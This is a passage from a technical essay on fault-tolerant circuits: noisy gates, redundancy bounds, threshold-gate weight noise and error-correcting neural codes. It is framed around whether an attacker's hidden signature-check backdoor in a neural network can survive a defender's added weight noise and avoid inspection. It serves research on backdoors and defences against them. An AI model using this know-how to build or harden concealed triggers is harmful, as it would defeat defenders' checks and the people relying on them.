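Bundles only have to grow with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a constant times L log L gates is enough to replace a circuit of L gates if e is small enough. Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved this in 1977, and Pippenger gave an explicit construction in 1985.

The constant factor can matter more than the logarithm. In von Neumann's example with e = 0.005, making a malfunction ten times less likely took about 1,200 more lines per bundle. Tan and Chuang calculated the best bundle size for NAND gates with the same error rate, assuming that the lines in a bundle err independently. A tenfold improvement takes about 640 more lines with two restoring layers after each computing layer, but only about 26 with four. Using four restoring layers instead of two therefore reduces the bundle needed for a failure probability of 10^(−10) from 6,400 lines to about 260. It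 also reduces the number of gates that replace each original gate, across all layers, from 19,000 to about 1,300. In a circuit that reuses results, the lines are not fully independent, so real bundles would have to be larger than these figures.

Researchers know less about how many extra layers are necessary. According to Hajek and Weller, a reliable circuit is possible at e = 0.001 if about 31% of its layers only correct errors. Feder's lower bound, which holds for some functions, is only 0.2%.

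For some functions, noise increases the number of gates needed by a logarithmic factor, whatever the design. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1. Without noise, computing the parity of n bits takes n − 1 exclusive-or gates. Dobrushin and Ortyukov claimed in 1977 that it takes on the order of n log n gates when the gates are noisy. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found questionable steps in their argument and published a new proof in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991).

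Both proofs begin by moving some of the noise from the gates to the wires. A two-input gate that fails with probability e behaves exactly like a suitably adjusted gate whose input wires each flip their bit with probability e/2. An input bit that enters the circuit on m wires therefore has probability (e/2)^m of being flipped on all of them. When that happens, the rest of the circuit receives exactly what it would have received if the bit had been the opposite, so no later gate can detect the mistake. For parity, one such mistake reverses the answer. If there are many input bits and m is small, several bits will probably be flipped on all their wires, and the number of these bits is almost equally likely to be odd or even. To prevent this, m has to grow in proportion to log n.

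The lower bound is far below the number of gates that current constructions use. With e = 0.01, a million input bits and an allowed error of 5%, each input bit must enter the circuit on about 3.2 wires on average, so the circuit needs at least 1.6 million two-input gates, compared with 999,999 if the gates were perfect. For 1,000 input bits, the bound is lower than the number of gates parity needs without any noise. The true overhead could therefore be anywhere from less than a factor of two to the factor of a thousand or more that current constructions require.

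Gács and Gál (1994) extended the bound to any function with high sensitivity. A function has sensitivity s if, at some input, changing any one of s bits changes the answer. They proved that such a function needs on the order of s log s gates. Intuitively, if noise has already flipped many bits, one more flip is hard to detect, so the circuit cannot distinguish the original input from a neighbouring one that needs the opposite answer. In *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*, Gál shows that the bound also holds when small groups of bits must be changed together to change the answer.

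A signature check has high sensitivity, because changing any bit of a signed message makes it reject. But the bound depends on the number of bits the check reads, which may be far smaller than its number of gates. Most of the gates in a verifier repeatedly mix a short string, and the theorem doesn't require a logarithmic factor for those, so it leaves open whether fewer than L log L gates could protect a verifier.

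Pippenger also proved that almost all Boolean functions need only a constant redundancy factor. This result doesn't help an attacker much, because almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates even without noise. A practical signature check needs far fewer gates, so it isn't typical in this sense.

### Storing and computing in codes

A bundle is a simple error-correcting code that repeats one bit N times. Storing K bits in separate bundles requires larger bundles as K grows. Better codes protect many bits together. In 1968, Michael Taylor showed that a memory made of unreliable parts can store K bits using a number of parts proportional to K, so the redundancy factor stays constant.

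Taylor used low-density parity-check codes, in which each check involves only a few bits. A noisy gate can therefore do its part of the correction without reading the whole memory, and its mistakes affect only a few bits. The method requires large blocks of data and components with error rates below a fixed limit. It only stores the bits, which is much easier than computing with them.

Even a tiny code can make it hard to compute on encoded data. One example is the code containing all three-bit words with an even number of 1s. The bitwise exclusive-or of 110 and 011 is 101, which is also in the code, but their bitwise AND is 010, which is not. A circuit can therefore apply exclusive-or directly to encoded data, but AND requires a more complicated procedure. Decoding the data first would expose the bits to noise during the computation. Repeating each bit avoids this problem because any gate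 can act on each copy separately.

Daniel Spielman found a way around this for parallel computers in 1996. He encoded the states of many processors together using polynomial-based codes, which allow multiplication as well as addition. A computation with w processors and t time steps can then run reliably on faulty processors if both numbers are multiplied by some power of log w. The probability of failure is at most t × exp(−w^(1/4)). For large enough w, this is far smaller than repetition could achieve with the same redundancy.

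His method assumes that the input arrives encoded and that the output can remain encoded. A hidden circuit could encode its input with noisy neurons, but it must output one ordinary bit. The method's advantage also appears only at a large scale. For w = 100,000, the bound on failure is about 2 × 10^(−8) per time step. Bundles of about 200 lines achieve the same bound, according to Tan and Chuang's figures for four restoring layers. Simple repetition is probably better for a circuit with 100,000 gates, most of which do not work in parallel.

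### Gates with very many inputs

The results so far assume a fixed fan-in, but a neuron can have thousands of inputs. Without noise, a large fan-in lets a circuit compute in a few layers what would otherwise take many. In the shallow version of Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check, one neuron could take the AND of thousands of test results.

AND gates with many inputs fail under noise. If a gate reads 1,000 results that should all be 1, and each is wrong with probability 0.01, all of them arrive correctly only about 4 times in 100,000, so the gate outputs 0 almost regardless of the input. *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, 1993) uses this to prove that noisy AND, OR and NOT gates can compute only a narrow class of functions in a fixed number of layers, even with unlimited fan-in and any number of gates. With such gates, even checking whether two n-bit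 strings are equal takes a depth of at least order log n / log log n.

Threshold gates can do better because they count how many of their inputs are 1. Hajnal and colleagues copy each part of the circuit many times, feed all the copies into the next gate and adjust its threshold for the expected number of errors. Suppose a gate has to take the AND of 1,000 tests, each wrong with probability 0.01, and the attacker makes 660 independent copies of each test. If every test should give 1, the gate receives about 653,400 ones on average. If one test should give 0, it receives about 647 fewer. A threshold halfway between these averages is 323, or four standard deviations, from each, so random errors rarely push the count across it.

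With this method, Hajnal and colleagues showed that a circuit of noisy threshold gates can replace any threshold circuit without adding layers. If every gate fails with the same known probability e, and e is small enough, the new circuit's error is at most 2e. The number of gates grows as a power of the original size, but the power can be large. For a four-layer circuit with s gates and weights of 1 and −1, their general bound is proportional to s^27. The AND gate above needs far fewer gates, but 660 copies of every test is still a lot, and the number of copies has to grow in proportion to the number of tests.

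The method also depends on knowing e very accurately. Suppose the tests in the example fail with probability 0.011 instead of 0.01. When all the tests should give 1, the average count falls by 660 to 652,740, which is below the threshold, so the gate usually rejects valid triggers. Making more copies does not help, because the shift and the distance to the threshold grow at the same rate. With 1,000 tests, an error of about 0.0005 in the estimate of e uses up the whole margin.

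Reischuk (1998), in *Can Large Fanin Circuits Perform Reliable Computations in the Presence of Noise?*, concluded that if designers know only an upper bound on the error rates, circuits of a fixed depth can reliably compute only a tiny subset of all Boolean functions, whatever their size. This is true of threshold gates as well as AND and OR gates. Redundancy helps only for threshold circuits whose error rates are known exactly.

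Hajnal and colleagues assume that gates fail independently and that wires are perfect, while Reischuk also considers noisy wires, alone or combined with gate failures. Their results are directly comparable only for gate failures, where they are consistent. Hajnal and colleagues also allow unequal, unknown error rates, but only if none exceeds 1/(8a), where a is the largest sum of absolute weights at any gate. If that gate has 1,000 weights of 1, the limit is 0.000125. The limit shrinks as the fan-in grows, so it does not contradict Reischuk's result for a fixed error rate.

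If all the gates had the same unknown error rate, a circuit could cancel the shift by subtracting the outputs of reference gates that should always output 1. This doesn't work when the rates are unequal, because the reference gates may fail more or less often than the gates they are meant to correct. Neurons with noisy weights have unequal error rates, so an attacker would have to combine fewer results at a time. By the 1/(8a) rule, gates with ten inputs of weight 1 tolerate unequal error rates of up to 0.0125, and three layers of them are enough to combine 1,000 tests.

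Large fan-in is much safer for voting than for combining different bits. When a neuron reads 1,000 copies of the same bit, the number of 1s should be near 0 or near 1,000, so it matters little whether 1% or 5% of the copies are wrong. *A Note on the Complexity of Reliability in Neural Networks* (Berman, Parberry and Schnitger, 1992) uses extra fan-in to protect networks that originally had little. The resulting networks tolerate random faults even if faulty neurons behave in the most harmful way possible. The number of neurons grows from L to order L log L, and the running time grows only by a constant factor.

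Hajnal and colleagues also studied a threshold gate that never fails at random but is unpredictable when its sum is close to the threshold. Suppose this uncertain zone extends a fraction r of the total absolute weight on either side. A majority gate can still work perfectly if it has fewer than 1/(2r) inputs, which is 50 when r = 0.01. They proved that a circuit of depth d can be correct in all cases only if the function's sensitivity is at most (1/r)^d. With r = 0.01, a check that is sensitive to 20,000 input bits therefore needs at least three layers, however many neurons the attacker adds to each.

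## How much weight error can a threshold gate absorb?

The theorems on noisy gates assume a given error rate e. When weight noise causes the errors, an engineer can calculate e from the gate's margin, the number of inputs and the size of the noise.

The calculation is simplest if each bit is +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. A gate with k inputs adds a constant, the bias, to its weighted sum instead of comparing the sum with a threshold. It outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin g is the smallest distance between the total and zero.

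Suppose every weight and the bias are off by at most d. Since each input is +1 or −1, an error in a weight moves the total by exactly the size of that error, up or down. The k + 1 errors together move it by at most d(k + 1), so the gate never gives a wrong output if:

d(k + 1) < g

No looser condition would be safe, because errors of size d that all push the total the same way can flip the output if d(k + 1) is larger than g.

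Random errors rarely all push the same way. If they are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, they move the total by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s√(k + 1). On an input where the total is only g away from zero, the gate is wrong with probability:

Q(g / (s√(k + 1)))

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Inputs with a larger total flip the gate less often.

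### A majority gate with noisy weights

A three-input majority gate with weights of 1 and a bias of 0 has a total of 3 or −3 when the inputs agree and 1 or −1 when they split two to one, so its margin is 1. By the first condition, the gate tolerates any errors smaller than 0.25.

With Gaussian noise of s = 0.1, the gate gets a given split vote wrong with probability Q(5), or about 3 in 10 million. About 5% of such gates have at least one parameter off by more than 0.25, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but almost all still work. At s = 0.2, the probability of getting a given split vote wrong rises to Q(2.5), or about 0.6%.

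This 0.6% is just below von Neumann's limit of 0.73% for triplication and below his 1.07% limit for NAND multiplexing, but that doesn't prove his constructions would work with these gates. His limits assume fresh errors that are equally likely on every input. Here, 0.6% is the share of noisy gates that always get one particular split vote wrong. About 3.5% of the gates fail on at least one of the six split votes, while almost none fail when all three inputs agree.

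More inputs make a gate more fragile if its margin stays the same. An AND gate with k inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −(k − 1) has a total of 1 when all inputs are +1 and −1 when exactly one input is −1. Its margin is therefore 1 however many inputs it has.

| Inputs to the AND gate | Errors always harmless below | Wrong on a minimum-margin input, s = 0.1 | Same, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.00003% | 0.6% |
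| 8 | 0.11 | 0.04% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 0.063 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 16% | 31% |

### Threshold gates in hardware

Engineers who build electronic threshold gates face the same problem, because manufacturing defects change the weights. In *A Fault Tolerant Design Methodology for Threshold Logic Gates and its Optimizations*, Goparaju and Tragoudas look for the weights that let a gate tolerate the largest defects. In *A Fault Tolerance Aware Synthesis Methodology for Threshold Logic Gate Networks*, Goparaju, Palaniswamy and Tragoudas (2008) apply the idea to whole networks.

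Aymerich and Rubio's *Fault-Tolerant Nanoscale Architecture based on Linear Threshold Gates with Redundancy* uses a NAND gate from this line of work. The gate takes inputs of 0 and 1, has two weights of −18 and a threshold of −25, and tolerates errors of up to 3.5 in both weights and the threshold at once.

The 3.5 comes from the same reasoning as before, except that an error in a weight has no effect when its input is 0. If one input is 1, the sum is −18, which is 7 above the threshold. Only one weight and the threshold can contribute errors, so the gate is safe if 2d is below 7. If both inputs are 1, the sum is −36, which is 11 below the threshold. Both weights and the threshold can contribute errors, so the gate is safe if 3d is below 11. The first condition is stricter, so d must be below 3.5.

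A threshold of −27, halfway between the two sums, would tolerate errors of only 3. The best threshold is closer to the sum that fewer errors can affect.

The choice of bit values matters even more. With bits of +1 and −1, switching an input changes the total by twice its weight. A NAND gate with weights of −18 and a bias of 18 then has a margin of 18 and tolerates errors of up to 6.

### Why small errors do not build up

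A threshold gate has only two possible outputs. As long as the errors in its weights and inputs shift the weighted sum by less than the margin, its output is exactly right and no error passes to the next layer. A digital circuit therefore tolerates some weight noise even without redundant copies.

A chain of neurons that pass on their weighted sums unchanged has no such protection. Suppose a number passes through 100 of them, each with a weight that should be 1 but has noise of s = 0.1. The errors multiply, and the result is typically between a fifth of the original number and 1.6 times it. Now suppose 100 threshold gates pass on a bit, each with a margin of 1 and two parameters with the same noise. The chance that any of them gets the bit wrong is less than one in ten billion.

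This protection ends at the margin. An error that exceeds it produces a completely wrong bit, which later gates treat like any other.

### Building the step from ReLUs

In a ReLU network, a hidden circuit can approximate the step between the two output levels with the pair of ReLUs from the first section, which had a slope of 4. If u is the amount by which the weighted sum exceeds the threshold, a pair with slope A computes:

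ReLU(Au + 0.5) − ReLU(Au − 0.5)

The ramp between 0 and 1 extends 1/(2A) to either side of the threshold. A gate with margin g therefore removes errors of up to g − 1/(2A), so a steeper slope A lets the gate remove larger errors. Inside the ramp, however, the pair multiplies any error by A, so with A = 20, an input error of 0.01 changes the output by 0.2.

A steep slope also amplifies the effect of noise in the weights that read the pair. If u = 0.5 and A = 20, the two ReLUs output 10.5 and 9.5, and the next layer subtracts one from the other to recover a 1. Noise of s = 0.1 in each of the two weights gives an error with a standard deviation of 1.4, larger than the bit itself. With A = 4 the standard deviation is 0.29, which is still more than half of a typical margin of 0.5.

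Putting the two ReLUs one after the other avoids this:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − Au))

If u is well above zero, the inner ReLU outputs 0, so the outer one outputs its bias of 1. If u is well below zero, the inner ReLU outputs a number larger than 1, and the outer one outputs exactly 0. Noise in the outer ReLU's bias can still shift the upper level slightly, but earlier errors smaller than the usable margin no longer affect it. The number of neurons is the same, but every gate now takes two layers.

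If the weights are exact, circuits lose little computing power when their gates switch gradually instead of sharply. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag proved in *On the computational power of sigmoid versus boolean threshold circuits* that circuits of any fixed depth compute the same Boolean functions with threshold gates as with gates whose output changes smoothly, if the circuits' size and weights grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

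### Absolute and relative noise

Multiplying a threshold gate's weights and bias by the same positive number c doesn't change its function, but it multiplies the margin by c. If the noise has a fixed size, a larger c therefore makes the gate more reliable. At s = 0.2, doubling the weights of the majority gate reduces its error on a split vote from 0.6% to about 3 in 10 million. An attacker can overcome this noise with larger weights, although these might reveal the circuit to someone who inspects the model.

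With relative noise, the error in each weight w has standard deviation r times w. Multiplying the weights by c therefore multiplies the errors by c too, and the gate is wrong as often as before. Floating-point rounding of weights is roughly relative, while the Gaussian noise that Eggen and colleagues added was absolute.

Aymerich and Rubio's error formula has the same property. In their model, the input voltages and the threshold level drift at random, and the weights multiply the drift in the inputs. Rescaling the weights and threshold together leaves the error rate unchanged, so Aymerich and Rubio reduce it by averaging N copies of each input. If all the drifts have a standard deviation of 10% of the voltage that represents a 1, their formula gives an average error of 1.3% with one copy and 0.19% with ten. More copies can't bring it below 0.13%, because averaging the inputs doesn't reduce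 the drift in the threshold.

They report that their design tolerates a device error rate of about 0.25 with ten copies, compared with 0.0018 for NAND multiplexing. The comparison is too favourable to their design because they count a device as faulty when its threshold drifts further than a set amount, even if the gate still gives the right output. On the input they tested, their formulas imply that a gate with a nominal error rate of 0.25 gives the wrong output only about 6% of the time.

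Absolute noise can do extra damage by creating unwanted connections. In a dense layer, each neuron has a weight for every neuron in the layer before, and a hidden gate needs weights of 0 for the neurons it should ignore. Absolute noise turns these zeros into small random weights, while relative noise leaves them at zero. Suppose the majority gate sits in a layer that receives 1,000 values of about +1 or −1, and only three of them are its proper inputs. With absolute noise, the total then has 1,001 noisy parameters instead of four. At s = 0.1, the gate gets a split vote wrong 38% of the time, compared with 3 in 10 million without the extra connections. Making its weights and bias 16 times larger reduces the error rate to about 2 in 10 million.

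### Gates that need enormous weights

A single threshold gate can compute some functions only if its weights are very unequal. One example is checking whether X ≥ Y for two n-bit numbers. The gate gives the bits of X the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1), gives the bits of Y the negatives of those weights, and has a bias of 1. Each bit has to outweigh all the lower bits combined. With bits encoded as +1 and −1, the total is 1 if the numbers are equal and −1 if X is smaller by one, so the margin is 1. For 64-bit numbers, the largest weight is 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18.

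With relative noise of 1%, such a gate can compare four-bit numbers almost perfectly. For eight-bit numbers, it is wrong 32% of the time when they are equal or X is smaller by one. For two long numbers chosen at random, it is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, because they are rarely close. Whether this fragility matters therefore depends on which numbers the circuit has to compare.

A single gate can't do the comparison without large weights. Håstad (1994), in *On the size of weights for threshold gates*, notes that comparing two n-bit numbers requires whole-number weights of essentially 2^n. He also constructed a function that needs far larger ones. Its gate checks a long list of properties of the input in order of priority, and the first one that isn't neutral decides the output. For 1,024 inputs, his bound implies that every weight must be at least about 2^3,752, whereas comparing two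 512-bit numbers, which also takes 1,024 inputs, requires only about 2^512. No threshold function of 1,024 inputs needs weights above about 2^4,102, so his example is close to the worst possible.

### Many small gates instead of one large one

A designer can avoid large weights by spreading the function over more gates. Three-input majority gates are enough to compare two numbers. The first layer computes two bits for each pair of digits: whether the digit of X is greater, and whether it is at least as large. Later layers combine neighbouring groups of digits. A majority gate computes the "greater" bit for a combined group from both bits of the higher half and the "greater" bit of the lower half. If the higher halves differ, their two bits agree and set the output; if they are equal, one bit is 0 and the other is 1, so the output matches the lower half's bit. A second gate computes the "at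 least as large" bit in the same way, using the lower half's "at least as large" bit instead.

*New VLSI Complexity Results for Threshold Gate COMPARISON* (Beiu, 1996) reviews other designs that trade off size, depth and weights differently. One has two layers, the first of which compares the digits in groups. Another has three layers of AND and OR gates with up to n inputs each. The table applies the formulas above to 64-bit numbers and assumes bits of +1 and −1. The last two columns give the chance that the weakest gate is wrong on a minimum-margin input.

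| Design | Gates | Layers | Largest weight | Absolute noise, s = 0.1 | Relative noise, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gate | 1 | 1 | 2^63 | 19% | 50% |
| Groups of eight digits | 16 | 2 | at most 256 | just under 1% | almost 50% |
| AND and OR gates | 191 | 3 | 1 | 11% | 44% |
| Tree of majority gates | 247 | 7 | 1 | 0.00003% | 0.0000004% |

The AND and OR design does badly even though all its weights are 1. Its largest gates have 64 inputs and a bias of 63 or −63, so a 10% error in the bias alone is several times the margin. The majority tree needs the most gates and layers, but at s = 0.1 the chance that any of its 247 gates errs on a given input is below 1 in 10,000. Chip designers have other reasons to prefer small gates. When Beiu estimated chip area and delay together, the best designs had gates with only about four to seven inputs. He also notes that manufacturing technology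 limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights on a chip.

Even threshold functions that don't divide as neatly as comparison can be computed without large weights. Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov (1992), in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates*, proved that two layers of small-weight gates can replace any threshold gate, and that a whole circuit of fixed depth d can be converted to small weights with only d + 1 layers, down from 2d + 1 in the best earlier result. Small weights grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, so repeating each input wire as often as its weight requires turns the circuit into one made of majority gates. The number of gates also grows polynomially, but the exponent rises exponentially with d. The proof shows that a suitable circuit exists but gives no practical way to find it.

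Goldmann and Karpinski's *Simulating Threshold Circuits by Majority Circuits* gives an explicit construction for circuits of any depth. It works because a gate's output depends only on the sign of its total, and the leading digits usually determine that sign.

1. For each possible size of the total, from 2^l to 2^(l+1), a group of small gates works with weights from which the digits too small to matter at that size have been dropped.
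2. The group keeps only each weight's remainder after division by a prime number, which limits how large the weights can be.
3. The group contributes +1 or −1 if the total appears to be in its range, and 0 otherwise. Normally only one group responds.
4. Dropping digits and taking remainders gives wrong results for some inputs. The circuit therefore repeats the calculation with many different primes and many different multiples of the original weights. For any input, most of these repetitions are correct, and the output gate adds up all their results.

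The new circuit's size is at most proportional to (log W)^12, and its weights are at most proportional to (log W)^8, where W is the larger of 2^n and the biggest original weight, and n is now the number of inputs to the gate. These bounds are polynomial, but the numbers are enormous. To compare two 64-bit numbers, the construction repeats the calculation about 2 × 10^25 times, and some of its weights are around 2^55, not much smaller than the original 2^63. The majority tree makes the same comparison with 247 gates.

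Circuits designed only for comparison are smaller. Alon and Bruck's *Explicit Constructions of Depth-2 Majority Circuits for Comparison and Addition* describes a two-layer comparison circuit, but for 64-bit numbers the method adds up about two billion terms, each of which takes further gates to compute. *Trading Weight Size for Circuit Depth* (1998) also gives a two-layer circuit, much smaller than the one the general method would produce.

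Similar results hold for ReLU networks. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, proved that a somewhat larger and deeper network of threshold gates, with weights of only −1, 0 and 1, can replace a fixed-depth ReLU network with any real weights on Boolean inputs. The proof assumes exact weights, and the threshold gates may still have many inputs and small margins relative to the noise.

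An attacker who builds a signature check from ordinary two-input logic gates doesn't need any of these conversions, because all the weights are already 1 or −1. The attacker needs large weights only when merging several layers into one gate to make the hidden circuit shallower.

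## Which kinds of error do extra copies correct?

Errors smaller than a gate's margin disappear at the gate's output, while larger ones become wrong bits. Voting among copies removes wrong bits if the copies tend to go wrong separately. Von Neumann assumed that they do, but this depends on where the errors come from.

| Kind of error | Do copies fail independently? | What copies achieve |
|---|---|---|
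| Fresh bit flips | Yes, by assumption | Voting removes most errors |
| Fresh noise in continuous outputs | Yes | Averaging N copies divides the noise by √N |
| Fixed random weight errors | Yes on a given input, if each copy has its own weights | Voting works, but running the same input again doesn't |
| Rounding | No, identical copies make identical errors | Nothing |
| Faults placed by an adversary | No | Depends on what a faulty gate can output |

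### Fresh bit flips

Most of the theory concerns components that fail for one step and then work normally again. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács (1986) wrote that permanent failures may matter more in practice, but that researchers had not studied them "in the same generality". He expected many of the same techniques to work for both.

A connection can drop out and make a neuron output 0, which is a fresh error much like a bit flip. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (Zlokapa, Tan et al., 2022) adapts von Neumann's repeated voting to this case. Because a ReLU can output any positive number, the paper replaces the majority of three copies with their median. If all three copies should output 0.8 and one drops to 0, the median is still 0.8, whereas the average is 0.53.

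Four ReLUs can compute the median of three positive numbers a, b and c:

x = ReLU(a − b)
y = ReLU(c − a + x)
z = ReLU(b − c + x)
median = ReLU(a + b − c + y − z)

These ReLUs can drop out too, so the scheme builds each of them from three copies at the next level, and so on. In simulations, repeating the scheme made errors as rare as desired if each ReLU failed less than about 3.72% of the time. The threshold for a similar scheme built from NAND gates was 2.36%.

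### Fresh noise in continuous outputs

Copies are much less effective when every output is slightly wrong. If each of N neurons outputs the right number plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, their average has noise of s/√N. Making the noise 100 times smaller therefore takes 10,000 copies. With bit flips, the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired improvement.

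Zlokapa and colleagues looked for a better code in the brain. Grid cells, which help mammals navigate, fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations, and different groups of cells have different spacings. The activity of one group fits many possible positions, but the activity of several groups combined can identify the right one.

Their mathematical version uses whole numbers with no common factors, called moduli, as the spacings. To encode a number x, the network divides it by each modulus and keeps only the fractional part, called a phase. With moduli of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the number 7 becomes the phases 0.33, 0.75 and 0.40. Each whole number from 0 to 59 has a different set of phases. If the network uses only a few of these numbers, their sets of phases can be far enough apart to tolerate noise.

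To decode noisy phases, the network compares them with the phases of each permitted number. For each modulus, it takes the cosine of 2π times the difference, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the worst mismatch. It adds these cosines and chooses the number with the highest total. Suppose that the permitted numbers are 0, 7 and 14, and that noise has changed the phases of 7 to 0.43, 0.70 and 0.50:

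| Permitted number | Phases for 3, 4 and 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −2.22 |
| 7 | 0.33, 0.75, 0.40 | 2.57 |
| 14 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.10 |

The decoder correctly chooses 7, although every phase is wrong.

The network can compute with the phases directly. If 0 stands for a 0 bit and 7 for a 1 bit, a NAND gate works as follows:

1. It adds the two inputs' phases. The sum represents 0, 7 or 14, depending on how many inputs are 1.
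2. It decodes the sum. Neurons with sine and cosine activation functions calculate the scores, and one neuron for each permitted number fires if that number wins.
3. It encodes the answer, using the phases of 0 if the sum was 14 and those of 7 otherwise.

Changing the weights in the last step makes the same gate compute AND, OR or exclusive-or. All of these neurons are noisy, but a correct decoding removes the noise that has built up so far. The next gate therefore receives only the noise added since then.

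The code works because the scores of the right and wrong numbers separate as the number of moduli M grows. The average score of the right number grows in proportion to M, the wrong numbers have an average score of 0, and the random variation grows only as √M. For a decoding error of at most δ, the calculation gives:

M ≈ e^(βs²) × (1 + 2s²) × ln(1/δ)

The number of moduli, and with it the number of neurons, therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, as it does for bit flips. The constant β depends on the size of the gate and its weights, and is at least 4π² (about 39). Large noise therefore requires many neurons, because the factor e^(βs²) is at least 19,000 at s = 0.5 and more than 10^17 at s = 1.

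This calculation assumes that:

- the noise is fresh, Gaussian and independent in every neuron;
- the weights that encode and decode are exact;
- the gate multiplies its inputs only by whole numbers, whose sizes add up to no more than a fixed limit;
- there are many moduli, all much smaller than the gaps between permitted numbers;
- the gate has many inputs, with weights that roughly follow a Gaussian distribution.

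A separate calculation for NAND gates, which have only two inputs, doesn't need the last assumption.

The theorem covers Gaussian noise and dropped connections. If both are below certain thresholds, a network of noisy neurons can compute any Boolean formula of L gates with an error of at most δ. An earlier version of the paper, *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022), stated that this takes on the order of L log(L/δ) neurons. The later version claims only L times some power of log(L/δ), which is the safer figure.

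The theorem also allows each neuron only a fixed number of inputs, but each decoding neuron has to read all M phases. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore fix M. The grid code then only has to bring the error of a NAND gate below 8.9%, the threshold that Evans and Pippenger proved for formulas. Above this layer, ordinary repetition of NAND gates can reduce the error as far as necessary. The noise has a threshold because the number of inputs is limited. With unlimited inputs per neuron, enough moduli could overcome any amount of Gaussian noise.

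In simulations with 10 moduli and 3,000 copies of each phase, the thresholds were about s = 1.4 for Gaussian noise and 70% for dropped connections. The paper's figures for noise in biological neurons, about s = 0.5 and 50%, are below both thresholds, where computation is reliable.

Much of the error correction in this result comes from plain averaging. Averaging 3,000 copies reduces noise of 1.4 to 0.026 before the grid code corrects anything. The network can tolerate so many dropped connections because the dropout rate is known. If 70% of connections drop out, the average falls to about 30% of its proper value, and the network divides by 0.3 to compensate. This method requires many neurons, with 30,000 for a single encoded bit.

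### Continuous noise in a circuit that computes bits

A hidden circuit doesn't need to preserve continuous values, so it can avoid most of this overhead. Suppose a bit is +1 or −1 and N neurons carry it, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. A threshold neuron that adds their outputs makes a mistake only if the average has the wrong sign, which happens with probability Q(√N/s). At s = 1, this is 16% for one copy, 0.08% for ten and about 3 in 10 million for 25. The noise in the average still falls only as 1/√N, but the chance that it flips the bit falls exponentially with N.

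A comparison in the earlier version by Zlokapa and colleagues shows the benefit of turning noisy values back into bits. It uses two kinds of NAND gate, both of which add Gaussian noise to their output. The first kind replaces each input with its sign before computing NAND. The second puts the noisy inputs directly into the expression (1 − x − y − xy)/2, which equals NAND for exact bits. Formulas built from the first kind can compute reliably if s is below 0.74, compared with 0.34 for the second.

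If the noise has a fixed maximum size, a large enough margin prevents all the errors it would cause. *Neural Networks Built from Unreliable Components* (Karbasi, Salavati and colleagues, 2013) studies a network that stores patterns and repairs damaged ones. If a neuron's firing threshold is at least as large as the greatest possible noise, internal noise alone never causes a mistake. In the paper's simulations, a little internal noise sometimes even improved the repair, because it moved the network out of states where a noiseless one got stuck.

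Codes can also outperform copies when continuous errors are rare but large. In *CodeNet*, Dutta, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a network on handwritten digits using many processors, each of which had a 0.03% chance of returning garbage in any major step. They stored each layer's weights in an error-correcting code spread across the processors. Training to 89% accuracy took 2,322 seconds on 38 processors, compared with 14,140 seconds on 40 processors for a scheme with two copies of everything. Comparing two copies can reveal an error but not which copy is right, so training had to return to an earlier saved state each time. The coded scheme relies on a few small checking steps being error-free. It also has to treat each layer separately, because the activation functions between layers do not preserve the code.

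### One draw of weight noise

The defender adds weight noise only once, so a majority gate that outputs 1 for the inputs 1, 0 and 0 makes the same mistake every time it receives them. An attacker whose trigger fails therefore gains nothing by submitting it again.

Extra copies still help if each copy has its own weights. When a fixed input passes through a circuit that uses each gate once, errors in earlier gates determine which bits the next gate reads, but they are independent of the noise in that gate's weights. The gate's chance of making a mistake is therefore at most the value given by the margin formula, whatever errors came before. For this input, the circuit behaves like one with fresh, independent errors, except that the error rates depend on the bits each gate reads.

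Von Neumann's triplication proof allows unequal error rates, so it applies here. A majority gate with weight noise of s = 0.2 is just within the proof's limit. Evans and Schulman's exact thresholds require equal error rates, so they do not apply in the same way.

The argument fails when copies share weights. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. If an attacker puts copies of a circuit at different positions, a single draw of noise affects them all. The copies make the same mistakes on the same bits, so voting cannot correct them.

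Reliability on each input also doesn't mean that every noisy network is reliable. Suppose any given trigger fails in 1% of noisy networks. The failures could be spread evenly, so that 1% of triggers fail in each network, or all triggers could fail in 1% of networks and none in the rest. However the failures are distributed, at most 10% of the networks can fail on 10% or more of the triggers, because the average failure rate is 1%.

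### One input or all inputs

A stronger requirement is that, after a single draw of noise, the circuit is right on all 2^n possible inputs. The simplest way to guarantee this is a union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

P(wrong on some input) ≤ 2^n × P(wrong on the worst single input)

If a circuit reads 256 bits, the probability of failure on a single input has to be about 10^77 times smaller than for the weaker requirement. The bundles don't have to grow by nearly that factor, because the failure probability falls exponentially with their size.

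Suppose a circuit has 100,000 two-input AND and OR gates, its bits are +1 and −1, and all its weights and biases have noise of s = 0.2. Each gate is replaced with N copies, followed by N restoring neurons that each read all N outputs with weights of 1. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1 for AND or 1 for OR, a single gate is wrong on a given input pattern at most 0.195% of the time.

The restoring neurons are much more reliable. If at most a fifth of the N lines are wrong, the weighted sum is at least 0.6N from zero. For N = 20, that distance is at least 12, while the absolute errors in the neuron's 21 parameters add up to only about 3.4 on average. The restoring neurons therefore almost never fail, and a bundle is at risk only if more than a fifth of its AND or OR gates err.

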